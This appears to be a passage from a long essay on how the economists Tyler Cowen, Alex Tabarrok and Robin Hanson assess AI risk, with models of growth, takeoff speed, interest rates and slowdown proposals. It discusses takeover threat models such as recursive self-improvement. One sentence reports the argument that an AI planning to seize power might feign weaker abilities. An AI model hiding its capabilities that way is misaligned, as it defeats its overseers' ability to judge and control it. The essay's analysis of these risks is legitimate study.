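Cowen also argued that people worried about AI were too willing to give up freedom and empower government over a risk that is far from certain. He said this on the podcast EconTalk, in a conversation he announced in Marginal Revolution's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). That year hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, Cowen predicted that it would produce more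 backlash than agreement, and objected first of all to the word "extinction."

### The demand for a model

Cowen also complained that after about twenty years of serious discussion, nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. He contrasted this with Covid and climate change, where anyone can inspect the models, decide whether they like them and see how well they fit the data. In April 2023 he wrote a post titled "Model this!" about a paper on why natural selection favors AIs over humans. According to New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), Cowen could not understand why its author saw so much force in the paper.

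A simple epidemic model illustrates the kind of thing he wanted, because its assumptions are explicit and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose each case infects R other people when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune, each case infects R(1 − v), and the epidemic shrinks once that number falls below 1. With R = 2.5, this happens once immunity passes 60 percent. A critic can measure R, or object that people do not mix evenly, and case counts will eventually settle the dispute.

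Most attempts to answer Cowen took a different form. Rohit Krishnan, an essayist, had already written a counterpart to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying a series of factors. Others offered the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which goes through a chain of steps: people build a capable planning system, it turns out to be misaligned, it does damage once in use, and nobody can undo it. Each step gets a probability conditional on the steps before it. This avoids the error of treating the steps as independent, but the probabilities are still mostly expert guesses. An economist would want a model that starts from what AI companies, regulators, hackers and the AIs themselves want and can do, and derives the takeover from how they interact.

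In a comment that Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that alignment researchers had published too few formal papers. He said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case for AI risk. But he doubted that a formal model would add much understanding, and thought it enough to show that power-seeking AI was a credible scientific hypothesis.

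The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner have since come closer to what Cowen asked for with "The Economics of p(doom)," which compares scenarios of extinction and growth. The newsletter Faster, Please! summed up the lesson as "Shut it down." Such a model can help people decide how much risk is worth taking for a given amount of growth, but those who disagree about the chance of extinction will enter different numbers.

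Cowen's demand for a mathematical model is a reasonable test of whether the argument is clear, since putting it into equations exposes missing steps, but it is too strict a test of whether to worry. Governments use war games and expert judgment to prepare for a war over Taiwan, even though nobody has a model that derives its probability from first principles. An epidemic also produces data from its first week, whereas an AI takeover might produce none until it was too late to use them. Cowen never put his own case for going ahead with AI into equations either, relying instead on the example of the printing press.

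### Why growth would rise slowly

Cowen argues that bottlenecks will limit the economic effects of powerful AI, because slow inputs such as regulation, energy and human habits restrict how much a faster input can add to output. In a 2026 keynote, he said human bottlenecks would let AI raise annual growth only from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, according to the summary in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). That increase would shorten the time an economy takes to double from about 35 years to about 28.

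Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Fifty do desk work and fifty do hands-on work, and each unit of output needs one unit of both, so output is 50. AI then makes desk work ten times as productive. If nobody changes jobs, output stays at 50, because there is still only enough hands-on work for 50 units. If people move to where they are needed, about 9 stay at their desks and 91 do hands-on work, and output rises to about 91. In general, output grows by the factor

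1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.82.

Even if desk work became free and instant, output would only double. In an interview with Mounk, the economist Luis Garicano gave the example of cancer drugs. He said AI can invent any number of compounds, but each must still go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

The arithmetic supports the direction of Cowen's claim more than his estimate of half a percentage point a year. If the economy in the example took twenty years to adjust, growth would be about 3 percentage points a year higher. An extra half point a year for twenty years would make the economy only about 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. With a tenfold gain in productivity, that means AI would have transformed only about a tenth of all work by then. Cowen's estimate therefore depends on slow adoption as well as fixed proportions.

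His argument also requires that there be some work AI can't do. In Hanson's scenario, where the economy doubles within months, machines do nearly every job, and if machines do the work in both halves of the example, there is no slow half left. When Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he found decades of 10 percent growth implausible, Mowshowitz answered that China had grown at about 9 percent a year since 1978. China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, but Mowshowitz replied that AI might give every country something to catch up with.

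Bottlenecks do less to limit the risk of catastrophe from AI than to limit economic growth. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, but an AI can break into computers or help somebody make a weapon without it. The danger could therefore rise rapidly even while output grows slowly.

### Cowen in 2025 and 2026

Cowen separates what AI can do from what it does to society, so he could announce the arrival of AGI and expect little to happen. On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. "I think it is AGI, seriously," Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He added that AGI was "not much of a social event per se," because people would need a long time to learn to use it properly. He did not expect stock prices to move much.

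Cowen gave no definition, and joked that he knew AGI when he saw it. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, though simple questions could still trick it, and that he did not mind if others refused to call it AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus refused in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025), where he called the argument "half-assed" and complained that Cowen rarely mentions prominent skeptics. By March 2026 Cowen was writing that "non-crazy people" expected AGI within a year or two, where AGI usually meant a machine that surpasses humans at most intellectual tasks or can do most non-physical jobs. By that definition, his announcement eleven months earlier had been premature. The quiet that followed o3 is therefore weak evidence about what a machine that met the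 definition would do.

China remained central to his view of policy. On the podcast The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he said that the smartest AIs are Western in outlook, and that this was arguably the biggest soft power win in history. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argued in a March 2026 column that nationalizing AI would give America's competitors the lead, since private companies had built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software.

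Cowen expects AI to disrupt jobs without causing mass unemployment. He told a New York audience in May that AI "will change most jobs," and Fortune (2026) reported that he thought the main difficulty would be adjusting psychologically and institutionally. He is less sure about politics. In a conversation announced that March in Hoover Institution's *Why Tyler Cowen Isn’t Worried About AI* (2026), he said his biggest worry was that AI would change governance in ways that are hard to predict, and possibly for the worse. He pointed out that political models are worse than economic ones. This concern puts him closer to people who worry about AI risk than his reputation suggests, because a government that works badly is less likely to notice and contain a dangerous system.

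That summer a friend asked Cowen what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he answered, "Not much." In The Free Press, he acknowledged that some AI companies might go bankrupt, but noted that Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), he told the worriers to buy options that pay out when markets fall.

### The end of economic intuition

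In his March 2026 monograph on marginalism, Cowen applies his doubts about human foresight to his own profession. Marginalism, which economists developed in the 1870s, is the idea that people decide by weighing one unit more or less. It explains why water is cheap and diamonds are expensive. Water is vital, but most people already have so much that another liter is worth little to them. Cowen announced the monograph on Marginal Revolution (2026), saying it was about 40,000 words long and written entirely without AI.

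Cowen (2026), in *The Marginal Revolution*, argues that this style of reasoning is dying out and that machine learning will end it. His main example is finance. In the 1960s economists derived a theory of share prices from the marginalist idea that each extra dollar is worth less to an investor than the last. This makes investors dislike risk, so shares that swing with the whole market should earn more. In 1992 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that this measure of risk did not explain average returns, and economists turned to models with a handful of factors. In a 2024 paper, Antoine Didisheim and colleagues used machine learning to build a model with 360,000 factors, too many for anyone to grasp intuitively. Its pricing errors were 54.8 percent lower than those of a standard six-factor model.

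Cowen expects other fields to follow. Researchers at MIT and Harvard have had language models play the buyers and sellers in an auction, fitted a model to the results and fed it back to the AI, with no human needed at any step. Cowen predicts that marginalism will survive inside such systems while economists lose their feel for it. He also raises what he calls a scarier possibility, that their intuitions were never very good and served partly as a security blanket. *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (New Savanna, 2026) reads the last chapter as surrender to the machines.

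The monograph is in tension with Cowen's earlier demand. In 2023 he would not take doom seriously without a model that people could examine, but in 2026 he reported that the best models in the best-measured part of economics were ones nobody could understand. His forecast of slow growth also relies on old-fashioned economic intuition. He can fairly answer that machine learning beat the theorists in finance because it had decades of prices to learn from. Nobody has data on an economy with superhuman AI, so forecasters still have to reason about it with simple models, and they should not be too confident in the results.

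### Tabarrok on work and wealth

Tabarrok has approached AI mainly through jobs. He and Cowen discussed the subject with an OpenAI interviewer, in a conversation summarized in Developments Today's *Tyler Cowen & Alex Tabarrok on AI, Jobs, and Economic Growth*. He made his most distinctive argument alone, in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), where he asked readers to imagine first that AI will cause 40 percent unemployment, and then that it will bring a three-day week. The first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful, but 60 percent of people working five days and everyone working three days add up to the same number of hours. The scenarios differ in who gets the work and the income, which he thinks governments control better than they control the technology. For instance, they could declare an "AI dividend" and add public holidays.

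He pointed out that this has happened before. Americans' working hours fell 40 percent, from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 now, with no matching rise in unemployment. The share of a person's life spent working fell from about 30 percent to about 10 percent over the same period. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, that a further fall to 5 percent over fifty years would be great.

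The precedent took more than 150 years, however, and the same fall within a decade would be about fifteen times as fast. Hours also fell because wages rose and people could afford to work less, while a worker whom AI replaces loses the wage along with the hours. Employers also do not simply give workers the time saved. Lichtenberg quoted a technology chief whose eight-hour task now took two hours, and who concluded that he could do 20 hours' worth of work.

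Tabarrok's reasoning implies that if AI did all the jobs, there would be plenty of wealth, but people would need some claim on it other than a wage. A Yale paper that Fortune (2026) described in April works through such a case. In it, computing power eventually far exceeds that of all human brains combined, labor's share of income falls toward zero, and most income goes to the owners of computers. Wages need not fall in that world, but people who own nothing would depend on a dividend that others had to vote for. Securing that dividend would be harder than declaring a holiday, because the owners would have a great deal of money to spend opposing it.

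Tabarrok does not expect to face this soon. He told Lichtenberg that the transition would be slower than "the doomsters" think and that so far AI had only added jobs. The American economy creates about 5 million jobs a month and destroys about 4.8 million, and he expects AI to be one more source of this turnover. If job losses rose by 5 percent and nothing else changed, though, total employment would start to shrink. He also thinks people underrate what AI could do for medicine, and cited an estimate by Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel that a cure for cancer would be worth $50 trillion. That figure measures what longer lives are worth to people, so much of the benefit would never appear in growth statistics.

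One of his worries is that AI may be too weak. In a post quoted in Jabberwocking's *AI is going to replace low-wage workers*, he compared AI cashiers with people in the Philippines who serve American shops by video. He feared that AI would replace these workers and end up "doing low-productivity work." A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a poorly paid worker takes away that worker's income and adds almost nothing to output. The blogger who quoted him replied that this could be true only briefly, since AI would soon do better work.

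On catastrophe, Tabarrok's (2026) *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* quotes a long passage by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a former skeptic. Aaronson wrote that September that the singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by AI, seemed to have started already. He cited AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and of dozens of other open problems in mathematics. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in our lifetimes, and that he had been wrong. Aaronson conceded that the problem was important, but not that extinction was likely, and he stressed how uncertain the outcome remained. Tabarrok added no comment, so the post is evidence that he found the passage worth reading, but not that he agrees with it.

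## Where the three differ, and what the evidence shows

| Question | Tyler Cowen | Alex Tabarrok | Robin Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will powerful AI come? | Called OpenAI's o3 AGI (April 2025) | No clear statement | Perhaps not for a century (2024) |
| How fast will it change the economy? | Growth rises from about 2 to 2.5 percent a year (2026) | More slowly than "the doomsters" think (2026) | Output could double every few weeks or months after the next great transition (2008) |
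| How likely is catastrophe? | A "distant possibility," with no number (2023) | No clear statement | Under 1 percent (2024) |
| What should governments do? | Go ahead, and leave AI in private hands (2023, 2026) | Share the gains, for instance through an "AI dividend" (2026) | Make developers show that they can pay for harm |

Cowen thinks powerful AI is already here and will change growth only a little, while Hanson thinks it is far off and will change growth enormously. They disagree partly because they define AGI differently. According to TBPN Digest, Cowen said in July 2025 that AI had met the original definition of AGI by passing the Turing test and matching experts at intellectual tasks. Hanson judges by how many jobs machines have taken, so he can think a system is nowhere near AGI when Cowen thinks it qualifies.

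They disagree more deeply about growth. Cowen's first reason for expecting a slow take-off is that inefficient and government-subsidized sectors make up a growing share of the economy and will be slow to use AI (*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, 2025). On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who used bottlenecks to dismiss the idea of modern growth. Cowen said he hoped he and the farmer would agree. The farmer would have been right for more than 3,700 years and then badly wrong. A year of 20 percent growth would refute Cowen's view, but it would fit Hanson's theory of growth and refute only his timing.

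### Has progress been sudden?

In the foom scenario of 2008, AI would improve very quickly and one project would keep the gains. The evidence since then has supported one of these claims more than the other.

AI has advanced faster than either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected when they debated. In September 2021 Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his arguments require. But so far Yudkowsky has been wrong about how AI would advance. The progress came from teams of engineers training large networks on human writing and other data, using a great deal of hardware, and not from a small program that rewrote itself.

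Recent evidence on speed comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. A model's loss is the average of −ln p over many pieces, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all scored on code the models had not seen. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

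AI that improves itself is one possible cause. gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, proposed a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then got two years of human research all at once. The earlier figures fit this well. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were almost three years apart. He warned that OpenAI had used only a small amount of test text and that a change in how its models divide up words might distort the comparison, but he still thought the figures should make people more confident that progress was accelerating.

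Loss is also an unreliable guide to what a finished model can do. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. Conversely, when OpenAI's loss began to fall sharply in 2026, two broader capability indexes showed no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesized that this was because models differ in how much they gain from writing out longer answers. The sevenfold figure is therefore much better evidence about one stage of training than about the speed of a takeoff.

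A second METR study, of Anthropic, addresses the question more directly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the study found the company's models had improved at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research explained perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did this under human supervision, and Anthropic relied on its own models to rate the work. If these numbers are roughly right, the first part of the loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008 now exists, though people are still involved in it.

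The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist raises a good objection to METR's guess in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress in OpenAI's models also sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. AI agents were then too weak to help much with research, so nobody credited them with the speedup. Anthropic's speedup of late 2025 may have come from the same technique, a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports this explanation of the 2024 speedup. One of its four measures, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these.

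### Will the gains feed on themselves?

A doubling of speed is not an explosion. To see what would make it one, let A be the ability of AI researchers, and suppose that A grows at the rate

k × A^(a − b),

where a measures how much better researchers speed up progress and b measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.8, each doubling of ability slows growth by about 19 percent. If b is only 0.2, each doubling speeds growth by about 23 percent, and the process runs away. So the dispute is about whether a or b is larger.

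*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) cites a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out on its own, since b can be well above zero and still be smaller than a.

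In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) made a broader case against an explosion. He then looked for evidence in how AI companies use their own systems. The usual measure is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can finish at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at 80 percent success, popular extrapolations from benchmarks gave tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a test, as Cowen and Hanson would expect.

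Patel disagrees, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics because people can check the answers and let an AI practice thousands of times. In 2023 the models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The comparison fits small experiments that finish in an hour. It fits the largest training runs less well, because they take months and cost too much to repeat a thousand times, so the comparison depends largely on whether small experiments predict the results of big ones.

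Smith has come to doubt that people concerned about safety should argue about an intelligence explosion at all. His view has some merit, since a model that can help somebody make a weapon is dangerous whether or not it can design its successor.

Growth statistics will not settle the matter quickly either. Alexander describes a test that Christiano proposed in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. By this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, and a four-year doubling would need growth of about 19 percent a year. Yudkowsky answered that regulators can keep useful AI out of the economy, and that an AI planning to seize power might pretend to be less able than it is. In either case, growth might change little until very late.

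### Has one project pulled ahead?

Hanson has done much better on this question. According to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equaled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index in November 2026 and trailed it by three points on another. The best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. The lead has also passed from one company to another. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI moved ahead with reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic caught up once it had its own speedup. Reasoning models were what Hanson calls a lump, but rivals copied them long before they could give one company control of anything.

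However, the industry is more concentrated than Hanson imagined. He expected thousands of contributors to trade small improvements, but a handful of very rich companies now build the strongest systems and keep some of them private. OpenAI's chart of its loss included an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, so comparing only released products can understate a company's lead.

A short lag is reassuring only while progress is fairly slow. Suppose a rival is always three months behind. If AI capacity doubles every three months, the leader has twice the rival's capacity. If it doubles every week, the leader is 13 doublings ahead and has about 8,000 times as much. The narrow gaps of 2026 are good evidence against a takeover by one project at the present speed, but a leader whose research suddenly became many times faster could still pull far ahead. Hanson's argument about concentration therefore still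 depends on his argument about speed.

### Can investors bet on doom?

Cowen has a different test for people who expect disaster. In 2026 he repeatedly challenged them to invest according to their fears, and suggested options that pay when markets fall. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI was mostly to buy. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) explained that these people believe AI will become enormously powerful and that this might lead to extinction. The first belief matters far more to an investor. He also mentioned prominent worriers who recommend options that pay only if the stock market rises a lot.

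A small example shows why he is right. An optimist is sure that a $100 share in an AI company will rise to $300. A worrier thinks there is a 70 percent chance of the same rise and a 30 percent chance that everybody dies. Since money has no value to the worrier if everybody dies, the share is worth 0.7 × $300 = $210 on average, and $100 kept in cash is worth 0.7 × $100 = $70. The share still beats cash three to one, as it does for the optimist, because the chance of doom reduces the value of both by the same proportion.

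An option that pays in a crash has the same defect, because the holder can't collect if the crash is the end of the world. Cowen's advice makes sense only for a worrier who expects some warning, either from survivable disasters or from other investors panicking while there is still time to spend the winnings. Yglesias did admit that it was a little embarrassing for worriers that their view looks so much like optimism.

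Markets also don't reward a correct long-term view right away. Cowen noted in The Free Press that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026. He didn't find that particularly worrying for AI, and by the same reasoning, people who worry about AI risk need not treat a few good months for the stock market as refuting their view.

Interest rates avoid some of these problems. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that expecting extinction and expecting very fast growth should both push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who may soon be dead have less reason to save. People who will soon be rich also have less reason, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If people save less and borrow more, rates rise. A standard approximation is

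r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is ordinary impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ is how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and growth of 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If people expected 10 percent growth, it would be 11 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low long-term rates of the time that markets did not expect AI of either kind within thirty years.

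The method gives stronger evidence against explosive growth than against extinction. Alexander's 33 percent chance of extinction, if spread evenly over thirty years, would make δ about 1.3 percentage points. Government borrowing or an aging population can move interest rates by as much. Cowen's own forecast of an extra half point of growth would raise the rate by half a point, and so would a 14 percent chance of extinction over thirty years. An economist could not tell the two apart from the rate alone. The rate also reflects what lenders and borrowers believe, and most of them may never have thought about either possibility.

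### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

Someone worried about AI can still profit from being right if the bet pays them first. Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, made such a bet with Yudkowsky in 2017, paying him up front. Caplan had dismissed stories of AI turning on mankind as "just paranoid," in a comment that Scott Sumner quoted on Econlib that March. Sumner, also an economist, was not reassured, because he thought that when experts disagree this sharply, nobody knows enough to be calm.

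Under the terms usually given for the bet, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Let p be the chance of doom by then and r the real interest rate. Over thirteen years Yudkowsky breaks even when

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p).

With no interest, p is 50 percent. With 2 percent interest, the $100 grows to about $129, and p falls to about 35 percent.

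The bet reveals less about Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems to. At a real rate of about 5.5 percent, $100 doubles in thirteen years, so anyone who would otherwise borrow at that rate could take Caplan's money as an ordinary loan, even if they saw no chance of doom. If Caplan collects in 2030, that will show only that doom did not come by the deadline. Someone who had put the chance of doom at 35 percent would also have thought it 65 percent likely that he would collect.

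### Should AI slow down?

By 2026 many of the people asking for a slowdown worked at AI companies. In July more than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier," a petition urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company had helped shape the wording. The signers acknowledged that no company was in a position to stop alone.

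More detailed proposals followed in the autumn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits for measures such as pretraining loss. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss figures, but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

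One drawback, Lorica explains, is that companies that reached a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also spend the wait finding better training methods. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 happened with almost no change in loss, so a limit on loss alone would not have prevented it.

Cowen had already argued against slowing AI in a March 2026 column in The Free Press. He granted that the government might be tempted to put brakes on AI, but warned that America's enemies would not do the same. That summer, again in The Free Press, he answered "Not much" to the question of what could significantly slow AI, and added that "the logic of artificial intelligence" would do more than anything else to set the pace.

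The petitioners agree with Cowen that stopping alone would not work, so they want a common rule. Economic theory partly supports them, because a company that races ahead keeps the profit while everybody shares the danger, and economists usually accept that such a case calls for a tax, a rule or an agreement. Cowen disagrees mainly about whether governments can make an agreement that China would keep. According to Mowshowitz, Altman has said that AI companies agreed under a White House accord to develop common safety standards. That is more cooperation than Cowen's 2023 essay led readers to expect, but an agreement among American companies doesn't resolve his objection about China.

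In the passage Tabarrok posted in September 2026, Aaronson asked people to set aside their feelings about Amodei and Altman and admit that "the wonders and terrors are here." Aaronson's request is not a position on slowing down AI, and Tabarrok did not add one.

Hanson's earlier proposals are more compatible with a slowdown than his reputation suggests. The compulsory insurance he proposed would slow the riskiest projects. His 2022 argument for waiting also depends on people acting once the evidence is clearer, and a limit that takes effect only when models reach a measured level of ability would let them do so. His argument counts against an immediate pause, but not against agreeing now on what would trigger one.
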